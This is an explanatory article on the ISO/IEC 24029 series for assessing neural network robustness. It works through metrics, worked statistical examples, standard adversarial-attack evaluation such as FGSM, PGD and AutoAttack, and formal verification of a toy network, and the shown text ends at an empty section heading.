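# ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 on assessing the robustness of neural networks

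## What is ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, and how does it define and classify robustness assessment?

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 is a technical report on ways to check whether a neural network keeps performing when conditions change. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the 31-page report in March 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 1: Overview*. SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of their joint committee on information technology (JTC 1), prepared the text. Arnault Ioualalen was its editor, according to *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024), a progress report from the SC 42 working group on trustworthiness.

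Engineers have validated ordinary software for decades before using it in cars and aircraft, and standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles require them to justify how they designed, built and tested it. Those methods do not always work for neural networks, which are hard to explain and sometimes behave unexpectedly because they are non-linear. Part 1 surveys methods evaluators can use instead.

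### What a technical report can and cannot do

TR stands for "technical report", a status that limits how the document can be used. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules (*Directives, Part 2*, 2018 edition), a technical report contains collected data of a different kind from the content of an International Standard, such as data on the state of the art. The rules define a requirement, marked by the word "shall", as a set of objectively verifiable criteria from which no one may deviate while claiming conformance.

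SC 42 confined the scope of Part 1 to background about existing methods. A company therefore cannot comply with it, and a network cannot fail it. A manufacturer who advertised a product as "compliant with TR 24029-1" would be making a claim that no auditor could check. (Even an International Standard binds nobody by itself. The obligation arises when a law or a contract refers to it.)

### Networks, perturbations and domains

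Take a network that sorts photographs into classes such as "car" and "airplane", the example with which ISO/IEC (2023) open Part 2 of the series. To this classifier a photograph is a list of numbers, *x*, giving the intensity of every pixel. From *x* it computes a probability *p*ₖ(*x*) for each class *k*, and it returns the class with the highest probability:

*f*(*x*) = the class *k* for which *p*ₖ(*x*) is largest.

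A neural network is a function *f* from inputs to outputs. It consists of many simple elements joined by weighted links. Training sets the weights, and each element applies a non-linear function to the values it receives.

A perturbation is any change that turns the input *x* into a different input *x*′. For example, fog, a tilted camera, a reflection or electronic noise can change a photograph of a car. Often the right answer stays the same, so the network's output *f*(*x*′) should equal *f*(*x*). The network's stability is the extent to which its output stays the same when the input changes.

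Some perturbations are deliberate. In an adversarial example, someone alters the photograph slightly, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier no longer answers "car". In Part 1, published in 2021, ISO/IEC count such errors among the "built-in malfunctions" of systems that rely on deep networks. They add that these malfunctions are not simple to fix and that the countermeasures known at the time worked only to a certain degree.

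Testing a neural network on every possible input would be ideal, but there are too many inputs. An image of *n* pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, can take 256³ⁿ forms. For an image of 40 by 40 pixels, that is 256⁴⁸⁰⁰, a number with more than 11,500 digits. When ISO/IEC circulated the proposal for Part 2, they gave this as one reason why neural networks need special treatment. They also noted that networks do not generalise evenly, so good results on some inputs may not represent the results on others.

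Evaluators therefore need to say which inputs matter. The domain is the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment in which the network operates. For the car classifier, these might be a minimum image size, daylight, a range of camera heights and a minimum visible share of the vehicle. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 gives similar attributes for a face detector, where faces must be at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% visible. A photograph of a car at midnight lies outside the car classifier's domain, so a wrong label for it doesn't show that the network fails within that domain.

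### The definition of robustness

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note to the definition, the document deals mainly with circumstances of the input data, such as a change of domain, but the definition also covers hardware failure. So if a faulty memory chip corrupts an image classifier's weights and it starts to label cars as airplanes, that is also a failure of robustness, even though the photographs are ordinary.

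Under this definition, robustness is relative to a system's starting performance. If one classifier labels 70% of photographs correctly in both sunshine and fog, while another drops from 99% to 90%, the first is more robust, although the second would still be the better choice in fog. A robustness result is therefore of little use to a buyer without the underlying performance.

"Any circumstances" is the harder phrase because no classifier could satisfy it literally. Every image classifier fails, for example, if the camera lens is painted over. SC 42 has nevertheless kept the wording in the draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which then separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. The phrase is usable only once someone lists the circumstances, which Part 1 makes part of its workflow.

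### The six-step workflow

Suppose a firm wants to use the car classifier in traffic cameras. The evaluator first states the robustness goals (step 1) by identifying what to test and choosing metrics that will show whether the network has met those goals. Together these form the decision criteria, which stakeholders can be asked to approve.

ISO/IEC give an example of an inadequate goal: the trained network has to be robust to inputs dissimilar to those in its training data. A network may meet this goal fully or not at all, depending on which input the evaluator picks. For example, a classifier trained on daylight photographs may well label a photograph taken at dusk correctly but mislabel a car buried in snow or a child's drawing of a car, though all three are dissimilar to its training data. Two evaluators could therefore report opposite results without either making a mistake.

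A testable goal must specify the inputs, the metric and the threshold. For example, a goal might require that adding artificial fog of a stated density to a fixed set of 10,000 daylight photographs lowers the share of correct labels by no more than two percentage points. These numbers are made up for illustration, and an evaluator would have to choose their own. ISO/IEC treat the evaluation as case-specific because different organisations and situations need different goals and metrics.

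After setting the goal, the evaluator plans the tests (step 2). This means choosing the methods, in practice usually a combination, and specifying the test environment, the ranges and types of data, and the edge cases. The evaluator also has to source the data, and ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 lists choices that can affect the result: how large and diverse the set is, whether it is real or synthetic, how far its outliers reach, and whether it includes adversarial examples. This step produces a testing protocol, which states the rationale, design, analysis and record-keeping of the tests. For more detail on the protocol's contents, the report refers to the plan that researchers write for a clinical investigation under ISO 14155.

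The evaluator then conducts the tests as the protocol prescribes, in the real world, in simulation or in both (step 3), analyses the outcome with the metrics chosen at the start (step 4) and interprets the analysis (step 5). Analysis and interpretation are separate steps because an average may not show important details. If the analysis yields a drop of 1.8 points in fog, for example, the evaluator might then find that nearly all the lost photographs show white cars, which matters a good deal to a traffic authority. Finally, the evaluator decides whether the network has met the objective, given the criteria and the interpretation (step 6).

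If it has not, the evaluator examines the process and returns to whichever earlier step was deficient. ISO/IEC suggest adding goals, modifying or adding metrics, measuring further aspects or planning the tests again. These examples all correct the assessment, and none involves retraining the network. That makes sense if the test was badly designed, but it also allows an evaluator to adjust the metrics until the network passes, although the records the protocol requires would show this. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC go further for several methods and require a threshold to be set before the assessment.

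### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 classifies the methods available in step 2 by the kind of evidence they produce, regardless of the perturbation, so any category can cover fog, rotation or adversarial noise.

| Methods | Evidence | Question about the system | Question when conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Metrics computed on specified datasets | Do its properties reach a target threshold? | How much does measured performance shift? |
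| Formal | Mathematical proof over a domain | Can one prove its properties over the domain of use? | Do the new conditions still lie in the domain where the proof works? |
| Empirical | Experiment, observation and expert judgement | To what degree do its properties hold in the scenario tried? | Do they still hold in other scenarios? |

One distinction is between methods that observe a network's behaviour and methods that prove something about it. Testing the car classifier on 10,000 foggy photographs shows how it behaved on those photographs, but its behaviour on any others has to be inferred. A proof covers every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has generated. For example, it might establish that the classifier keeps the label "car" for every rotation of one particular photograph by up to five degrees. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 uses the term "formal methods" broadly, to include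 techniques such as model checking, which examines a system's possible behaviours to see whether a property holds.

ISO/IEC divide observation-based methods into statistical methods, which rely on reproducible measurement, and empirical methods, which include subjective judgement. They acknowledge that a classification into observation and proof alone would have been workable. A test on foggy photographs is statistical if a second laboratory using the same network, photographs and metric should obtain the same figure. In an empirical assessment, engineers might ride along with a prototype for a month and judge whether its behaviour is satisfactory, and another group of engineers may judge differently. The engineers' data can still be used in a statistical analysis. ISO/IEC conclude that evaluators usually need to use statistical and empirical methods together.

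The boundary between statistical and empirical assessment is less sharp than the one separating both from formal proof. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 states that there is no general method for assessing whether a test dataset is relevant, and that the assessment often relies on human judgement. The second laboratory can reproduce the figure for the foggy photographs, but someone had to decide that they represented fog fairly. A statistical assessment therefore involves judgement before the measurement, while an empirical assessment involves it during the measurement. The distinction still helps readers of test results, who can ask for the dataset used in a statistical assessment or the names and reasoning of the observers in an empirical one.

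ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 describes statistical approaches as the most common, formal proof as increasingly used, and empirical approaches as a complement when the other two are insufficient or not viable. It does not rank the three by strength, and each has limits. Tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee anything about performance. In validation, evaluators usually have to approximate because there are so many input values and network parameters.

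For these reasons, ISO/IEC state that no current method assesses robustness as a whole. Each method gives a partial indicator, and the assessment relies on several of them together. Part 1 has a clause for each class of methods but none on combining their results. For example, a classifier might pass in fog and satisfy the test drivers but fail a proof at four degrees of rotation. The evaluator would then have to reach an overall verdict using only the criteria from step 1.

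### The series and its status

The parts that followed divide the subject along the lines of this classification.

| Part | Subject | Type of document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview | Technical report | Published March 2021, first edition current |
| 2 | Formal methods | International Standard | Published August 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft International Standard | Ballot closed, not published |
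| 5 | Application to other AI algorithms | Preliminary work item | Proposal received May 2024 |

Part 2, unlike Part 1, contains requirements. ISO/IEC still list the 2021 first edition of Part 1 as the published version, with no revision under way. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted the same text in December 2023.

Work on Part 3 has been slow. SC 42 approved the project in August 2023, but Filip reported in October 2024 that the group had cancelled two project meetings for lack of contributions and needed more experts. By then SC 42 had moved the work to a 36-month schedule, with the finished standard due by 21 August 2026. The draft is dated 8 December 2025. According to the Serbian standards body's catalogue, the ISO/IEC draft reached stage 40.60, the close of voting, on 28 April 2026. ISO/IEC still list it at that stage, and the deadline has passed without a final draft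 or a published edition.

The series has no separate part on empirical methods. Filip's October 2024 list of the working group's publications and projects included nothing on them beyond Part 1. The series' main treatment of them is therefore Clause 7 of that part, which covers field trials, testing after the fact and benchmarking.

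## What can tests and observation show about a network's robustness?

According to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021, judging a network's robustness from test results requires test data, a setting of the model, a metric and a method for reaching a decision.

The data should cover the conditions that matter for the application. ISO/IEC suggest using noisy data that the developers did not account for in training, data from a similar application, or data from a different but equivalent source. For the car classifier, photographs from another city's traffic cameras might be suitable.

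The setting of the model is the form in which the network runs. Developers often store the weights with fewer digits so that the network fits on a cheaper chip, and this rounding can change the network's label for a borderline photograph from "car" to "airplane". A laboratory test of the full-precision network therefore doesn't fully test the rounded version that runs in a camera.

### Metrics, and why they need a comparison

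The right metric depends on the task. For networks that predict a number, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 lists the root mean square error, the maximum error and the correlation between actual and predicted values. A network can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and in fog it is off by 1 metre in 99 cases and by 30 metres in one. The root mean square error is only about 3.2 metres, but the maximum error is 30 metres, which could cause a crash. Correlation can miss even errors that affect every estimate, since a network that underestimates every distance by 10% still has a perfect correlation with the true distances.

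Classifiers have a longer list of metrics, several of which are based on the confusion matrix, a table that counts which labels the network gave to each true class. Precision-recall and ROC curves show how the balance of errors changes as the evaluator varies the confidence required for the network to answer "car". Balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation coefficient and Cohen's kappa help when some classes are much rarer than others.

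When a class is rare, a large loss of robustness can have little effect on accuracy. For example, suppose a network is tested on 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show a car. In clear weather it finds 40 of the cars and correctly classifies 930 of the other 950 photographs, so its accuracy is 97%. In fog it answers "no car" every time. Its accuracy falls only two points, to 95%, although it has become useless for finding cars. Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy in each class, falls from about 89% to 50%.

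None of these metrics measures robustness by itself, because robustness is relative to a network's starting performance. Part 1 therefore has a subclause on "contrastive measures". *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites a definition of robustness as the difference between a network's correctness with and without perturbations.

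### A worked example with blur

Suppose an evaluator runs the car classifier on 2,000 sharp photographs and then on blurred copies, and accuracy falls from 96% to 91% (all figures are invented).

| | Right when blurred | Wrong when blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Right when sharp | 1,800 | 120 |
| Wrong when sharp | 20 | 60 |

The drop is (120 − 20) / 2,000, or 5.0 percentage points. Another 2,000 photographs would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error estimates how different:

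SE = √(120 + 20 − (120 − 20)² / 2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.58 percentage points.

A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 3.9 to 6.1 points. (If the evaluator forgot that the photographs come in pairs and treated them as two separate samples, the interval would be wider, about 3.5 to 6.5.)

If the limit is 3 points, the network fails because the whole interval lies above it. If the limit is 6, the measured drop meets it, but the interval also includes drops larger than 6. With 4,000 photographs and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 4.2–5.8 and the network would pass. The result also depends on the test. An evaluator who calculates only an upper bound from the original sample, at 95% confidence, gets 5.96 points and can declare a pass. The evaluator should therefore choose both the test and the limit before seeing the data.

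Part 1 calls for "an appropriate statistical test" at this step. The draft of Part 3 has a cruder pass rule, which compares only the measured drop with the threshold. A drop of 5.0 points therefore passes a limit of 6, however few photographs were tested. With 200 photographs instead of 2,000, the interval would run from roughly 1.4 to 8.6 points, and the network would still pass.

### Annex A and the empirical methods

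Annex A of Part 1 lists seven kinds of image perturbation: blur, homogeneous noise, brightening, vibration and rotation, atmospheric turbulence, blooming, and smear. Most of these have a physical cause in the air, the camera's mounting or its sensor. Blooming, for example, occurs when charge from an overexposed pixel spills into its neighbours, so headlights at night appear as enlarged white patches. Evaluators can simulate such effects at increasing strength and see when performance starts to decline.

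The annex's two categories for sound are attacks using audible sound and attacks using ultrasound. The bibliography of the Russian edition, *ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022/ISO/IEC TR 24029-1-2021* (2022), includes DolphinAttack, a 2017 paper on inaudible voice commands. An attacker shifts a spoken command up to ultrasonic frequencies, and distortion inside the microphone shifts it back down, so the voice assistant receives a command that people nearby can't hear. An evaluator who only adds noise to sound files would miss this attack, because it depends on the microphone hardware.

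Field trials, one of the empirical methods in Clause 7, can reveal problems of that kind because they use the whole system. ISO/IEC define a field trial as a trial of a new system in the actual situations for which it is intended, possibly with a restricted group of users. The bibliography includes trials of automated border control at Stansted Airport, a robot at a train station and a deep-learning system that clinics used to detect diabetic eye disease.

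A field trial can expose a network to conditions the evaluator did not think of, such as a clinic that photographs its patients in a dim room. But a trial can easily miss rare failures. If a driverless car completes 1,000 independent journeys without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

A posteriori testing means testing after the fact. The works on judging machine translation in the Russian edition's bibliography suggest one reason for it. A sentence has many good translations, so an evaluator often cannot write down a single correct output in advance and has to judge what the system produced. For benchmarking, the bibliography includes US government tests of face recognition software and a 2018 paper on why readers should interpret rankings in biomedical image competitions with care. Benchmarking is classed as an empirical method, even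 though a benchmark with fixed data and a fixed metric is reproducible, which is how Part 1 defines a statistical method.

### What the draft of Part 3 adds

The draft of Part 3 distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain (in-domain) from robustness outside it (out-of-distribution), using the example of a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany. Background noise, a poor microphone and rare loanwords test it in-domain, while Austrian German tests it out-of-distribution. Good results on Austrian German would help users in Austria judge what to expect, but would not mean that the developers designed the system for Austria. Familiar inputs in new proportions also count as out-of-distribution. For example, a recogniser tested on equal numbers of men and women may perform differently where 80% of speakers are men.

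The draft has five families of measures.

| Family | What the evaluator measures | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference in performance between expected and unexpected conditions | Pass if below a threshold |
| Targeted perturbation tests | Share of test cases with the wrong response to a known change | Pass if below a threshold |
| Separability | Estimated lower bound on the smallest change that alters the network's decision | Comparing models |
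| Failure probability | Estimated probability of violating a robustness property | Pass if below a threshold |
| Curvature | How strongly the surface formed by the network's outputs curves | Comparing models |

The draft's rule that evaluators set thresholds in advance applies to the three pass-or-fail families. ISO/IEC recommend against treating separability and curvature results as absolute verdicts.

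Evaluators can often run targeted tests without knowing the correct answers. To test a text classifier, an evaluator can swap neighbouring letters at random and count how often the output changes. In the blur example, at least 140 of the 2,000 labels changed, including those of the 20 photographs that became right, so the failure rate by this method is at least 7%. If the limit were 6 in both families, the network would pass on its performance drop and fail on stability. An organisation that chose the family after seeing the data could therefore choose whether the network passed.

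Separability methods estimate how far an input can move before the decision changes. If the class "car" scores *m* higher than the next class, and that lead can shrink by at most *L* per unit of change in the input, then any change smaller than *m*/*L* leaves the decision the same. The method that ISO/IEC cite estimates *L* from samples, using extreme value statistics. The samples can miss the point where the lead shrinks fastest, which makes the estimate of *L* too low and the network look more robust than it is.

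The fourth family deals with failures too rare for ordinary sampling. If a classifier mislabels one in a billion random variations of a photograph, an evaluator would need about a billion tries to expect a single failure. The draft cites a way round this by Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, who apply a technique called multilevel splitting. Let *s* be the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that the network fails when *s* ≥ 0. Between ordinary inputs and failure the evaluator places rising levels *L*₁ < *L*₂ < … < *L*ₖ = 0. The probability of failure is then a product:

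P(*s* ≥ 0) = P(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*s* ≥ *L*₂ | *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(*s* ≥ 0 | *s* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁).

Each factor is large enough to measure. The evaluator might draw 1,000 variations and set *L*₁ so that the worst 100 lie above it. The evaluator then copies those 100 and changes the copies in small random steps, never letting them drop below *L*₁, until there are 1,000 new samples, and repeats the procedure from there. If a tenth of the samples lie above the new level each time, nine rounds can estimate a probability of 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, with far fewer than a billion tries.

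The answer is still an estimate, and the random steps may never find a small, isolated pocket of failures. ISO/IEC therefore warn that methods in this family are not sound, although they can produce counterexamples. The result also depends on how the evaluator chose to vary the photograph. A failure rate of one in a billion under random noise is reassuring if the noise really is random, but an attacker would search for the inputs that fail.

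The ISO/IEC draft puts two measures of uncertainty in the same family, but its case for them is weaker. It treats low entropy, meaning that the network spreads little probability over rival classes, as a sign of robustness. But a network can be confident and wrong, and Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which networks with more uncertain predictions tended to be more robust to adversarial attack.

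### Adversarial attacks as a test

The draft treats adversarial robustness as part of in-domain robustness but has only two sentences on how to measure it. The evaluator can compute the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, using methods such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD).

Both use the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the network's error. Write *J*(*x*, *y*) for the error, or loss, on an image *x* whose right label is *y*. FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

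*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*x*, *y*)).

With ε = 8/255, a common choice for small images, no colour value changes by more than 8 steps out of 255. PGD takes many smaller steps of size α, recalculates the gradient each time, and pulls the image back whenever a pixel strays more than ε from the original:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*x*ₜ, *y*))),

where Π stands for the pulling back. PGD usually finds adversarial examples that a single step misses, because the loss is not a straight slope.

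Neither attack tries every image within the limit. When an attack succeeds, the network has certainly failed on that photograph. When it doesn't, some other change of the same size may still work, and only a proof could rule that out. So the error rate under any one attack is a lower bound on the worst-case error:

error under the attack ≤ share of photographs that *some* change within ε turns into errors.

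For a while, researchers could mistake a defence that only blocked the test's attack for one that made the network more robust. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel before it reaches the network. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so FGSM leaves the photograph unchanged and the measured error hardly rises, even if the network is as fragile as before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined this problem, known as gradient obfuscation, in 2018. One response was adaptive evaluation, in which the tester studies a particular defence and designs an attack against it. For example, the tester can attack a rounding defence by calculating gradients as though rounding were a smooth function, a technique called BPDA.

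Adaptive attacks take time and vary between testers. In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. A photograph counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it, so adding an attack can raise the measured error towards the worst case but never lower it. One of the attacks, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, which helps to expose defences that only hide gradients.

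The choice of attack can change whether a network passes a robustness test. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-101 network falls from 71.0% to 46.5% under PGD with 100 steps and to 42.2% under AutoAttack. If the largest drop allowed is 25 percentage points, the network passes under PGD but fails under AutoAttack. For the other three networks, the results under the two attacks differ by 1.6 to 2.5 points.

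The draft's "such as" allows AutoAttack, but it also allows a supplier to run FGSM once and report the result. This is a serious flaw when combined with the pass rule for performance drops, because a weaker attack makes a pass more likely. A useful clause would at least require the evaluator to state ε, the attacks and their settings, and any attempt to adapt the attacks to the network's defences.

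### What current benchmarks show

For the leaderboard described in *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run AutoAttack on every entry and also accept results from adaptive attacks. They generally exclude defences that randomise their output, have zero gradients or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because such defences often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

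According to RobustBench, the best model in April 2026 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was one from 2024. It labelled 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly and 73.71% under attack with ε = 8/255. An ordinary network of a similar type scores 94.78% on unaltered photographs and 0.00% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best score under attack was 42.66%.

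Even AutoAttack can overestimate a network's robustness. The MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would have ranked it first, but an attack with BPDA lowered its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which ranks entries by their AutoAttack scores, still names it as the most robust model, at 75.28%.

Most entries do much worse than the leaders. Bunzel calculates a mean accuracy under attack of 53.44% across 98 defended networks on CIFAR-10, and 46.69% across 30 on ImageNet, where ε is 4/255. The defended networks are also less accurate on unaltered photographs, scoring on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a related design. A buyer who expects bad weather but no attackers may not want to accept this loss of accuracy.

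Training against attacks can make a network less accurate in bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary network and three attack-resistant ones on 1,000 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, and the other three got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Such training does help on average across the many corruptions in that collection, but a good score under AutoAttack is no substitute for a fog test.

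A network that resists attacks does not necessarily sort images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two attack-resistant networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched the participants' choices about half the time (48.6–51.3%). This follows largely from the design, because one of the two networks had to match each choice and the other had to miss, so the average could only be 50%. Better evidence comes from 17 other attack-resistant networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

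## What can formal proof show, and what does Part 2 require?

Clause 6 of Part 1 lists two goals for formal methods, which prove a property for every input in a defined region. One of them, interpolation stability, concerns networks that estimate a number, such as the distance to the car ahead. The evaluator uses uncertainty analysis to work out how far the estimate can move when the inputs vary within their tolerances. Suppose a sensor reading may be off by 0.1, and the estimate never changes by more than 3 metres per unit of that reading. The error can then shift the estimate by at most 0.3 metres. This is a proof only if the limit of 3 metres per unit holds throughout the region, because a slope measured at one point gives only an approximation.

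The other goal is to find a maximum stable space, the largest region around an input in which the network's decision does not change. Part 1 lists three methods for finding it: solvers, optimisation and abstract interpretation. A network with two inputs is enough to show how they work.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Suppose a network computes

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *m* = *h*₁ − *h*₂,

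where ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. The network answers "A" if the score *m* is positive and "B" otherwise. For the input (1, 0.5) the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the answer is A. Now let each coordinate move by up to *e* in either direction, which gives a square of possible inputs. How large can *e* be before some input in the square gets the answer B?

In abstract interpretation, the evaluator sends the whole square through the network instead of single points. (Annex B of Part 1 explains the principle, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s for checking ordinary programs.) The simplest version keeps only the lowest and highest value at each step. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 1.5 − 2*e*, and the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at most 0.5 + 2*e*, so

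*m* ≥ (1.5 − 2*e*) − (0.5 + 2*e*) = 1 − 4*e*.

This proves that the answer is A for every *e* below 0.25. At *e* = 0.4 the bound is −0.6, which doesn't show whether the answer can change. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest *h*₁, which needs a low *x*₁, with the highest *h*₂, which needs a high *x*₁.

A more careful version keeps track of how *h*₁ and *h*₂ depend on the inputs. Once *e* exceeds 0.25, *x*₁ − *x*₂ can be negative, and the second ReLU has a kink inside the square. The evaluator can replace it with a straight line that lies above it. With *l* = 0.5 − 2*e* and *u* = 0.5 + 2*e*,

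*h*₂ ≤ *u* (*x*₁ − *x*₂ − *l*) / (*u* − *l*).

Subtracting this from *h*₁ and taking the worst corner of the square gives *m* ≥ 1.25 − 3*e*, which is positive when *e* is below about 0.417.

An exact solver checks each case. If *e* is below 0.5, both coordinates are positive, so *h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂. Where *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the score is 2*x*₂, which is positive. Where *x*₁ < *x*₂, *h*₂ is 0 and the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is also positive. The answer is therefore A for every *e* below 0.5. At *e* = 0.6, the solver can return a counterexample such as the point (1, −0.1), where the score is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.

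| Method | Lower bound on *m* | Proves the answer A for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4*e* | *e* < 0.25 |
| Straight-line bounds | 1.25 − 3*e* (from *e* = 0.25) | *e* < 0.417 |
| Exact case analysis | 1 − 2*e* | *e* < 0.5 |

Optimisation reaches the exact result by searching for the lowest score in the square. For each ReLU with input *z* between *l* and *u*, mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) adds a switch *a* that is either 0 or 1:

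*h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≥ 0, *h* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *a*), *h* ≤ *u* · *a*.

If *a* = 1, these conditions force *h* = *z*, and if *a* = 0, they force *h* = 0. Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of cases, so 100 of them give about 10³⁰ cases. Good solvers rule out most cases without examining them, but in the worst case the number they must examine still grows this fast. Reluplex, a 2017 solver cited in the bibliography of the Russian edition, ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022, handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

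Random testing can miss a failure that a solver would find. At *e* = 0.51, the network outputs B wherever *x*₂ is between −0.01 and 0, which is about 1% of the square. A test of 100 uniform random samples has a 37% chance of missing that strip entirely. A gradient attack would be more likely to find it, since the score falls steadily as *x*₂ falls, but a failed attack would not prove that the network is robust. Attacks are still useful alongside formal verification. Wang and colleagues explain that attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness and formal verification gives a lower one. An evaluator with only the interval proof and the counterexample at 0.6 would know that the true limit is between 0.25 and 0.6.

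The "largest" stable region also depends on the shape the evaluator allows. The limit for a square is 0.5, but the network outputs A whenever *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both positive, so a long rectangle could be stable with *x*₁ as high as 1,000. A supplier who reports a maximum stable space should therefore state its shape.

### Why ISO/IEC wrote Part 2

Part 1 describes these goals and routes but not how an engineer would use them. The ISO/IEC proposal for Part 2 lists questions the engineer would face: which property the system needs, how to translate it into terms a formal method can prove, which method suits it, and how to express the result at a higher level.

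Under Part 2, the evaluator builds a mathematical model that captures all the network's possible behaviours, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method. According to ISO/IEC, the result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. Their example is whether changing any one pixel of a photograph can change the label "car". For an image of 40 by 40 pixels, there are about 27 billion such altered images, and an evaluator with enough time and computers could test them all. With two altered pixels there are about 4 × 10²⁰, so proof becomes the practical option.

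### What Part 2 requires and what it recommends

Part 2 mixes requirements ("shall") with recommendations ("should"), sometimes in the same list. Clearly defined attributes *shall* determine the domain. The specification of the domain *should* be sufficient for the system's task, and the training data *should* be representative of the data expected in use. A developer can therefore claim conformance even if the training data is unrepresentative, but not if the domain is vaguely defined. The published text is stricter on this point than the 2022 draft, in which a domain only "needs to be" determined by clear attributes "to be of practical use".

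Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs *shall* also state a stability property. The evaluator *should* use such properties where the expected behaviour is regular, but not for chaotic systems, where a tiny change in the input may rightly change the output.

The distinction can disappear in translation. Azerbaijan's standards institute prepared an edition that it declares identical to the original, AZSTAND's *Süni intellekt (Sİ)* (2024). It uses the same verb form for "shall" and "should", so its readers need the English text to see which of the later clauses are binding. (It also translates "sound", in the logical sense, with the Azerbaijani word for a noise.)

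Part 2 also defines a bounded domain awkwardly, as a set with a finite number of objects. All images of a given size form such a set, but all valid English sentences do not. The square around (1, 0.5) contains infinitely many points if the coordinates are real numbers, so by this definition it is unbounded however small *e* is. It becomes bounded only when a computer stores the coordinates with a limited number of digits, and most verification tools ignore this limit.

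### The four properties

| Property | What the evaluator checks | Result for the two-input network |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same | The answer is A for every *e* < 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies | With *e* = 0.1, *m* stays between 0.8 and 1.2 |
| Relevance | Which inputs affect the output most | Near (1, 0.5), only *x*₂ affects *m* |
| Reachability | Whether a system can enter certain states | None, unless the network controls something |

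According to AZSTAND's text, stability suits decisions such as classification, and sensitivity suits networks that estimate a number. A stability criterion must specify at least the domain, the possible outputs and the expected property. Anyone comparing two networks must use the same task, domain and objective for both.

Formal proof alone can't settle relevance, which also requires human judgement. A proof can show that a car classifier relies most on the pixels showing the wheels, but someone has to decide whether that is a good reason to answer "car". Part 2 accepts that two networks can have completely different rankings of their inputs and both be acceptable. It therefore calls for a way to settle disagreements between experts, such as a vote.

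Reachability analysis is used for networks that make repeated decisions. Suppose a network steers an aircraft, and the evaluator wants to prove that the aircraft never collides with another. The evaluator divides the possible positions and speeds into small cells and uses a solver to find every command the network could give in each cell. A model of the aircraft's motion then gives the cells it could enter next. Repeating this produces a set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If the set contains no collision, the system is safe as long as the aircraft, pilots and winds behave as the model assumes.

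A note to the published definition of sensitivity appears to contain a mistake. ISO/IEC define sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change, but according to the note, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". In the note in the 2022 draft, sensitivity meant responding to informative changes, which fits the definition, so "less" in the published note should presumably be "more". Another published entry defines model checking as the "formal expression of a theory", which was the draft's definition of a model. Neither error changes a requirement, but an evaluator who relied on the note would rank two networks in the wrong order.

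### Local and global claims

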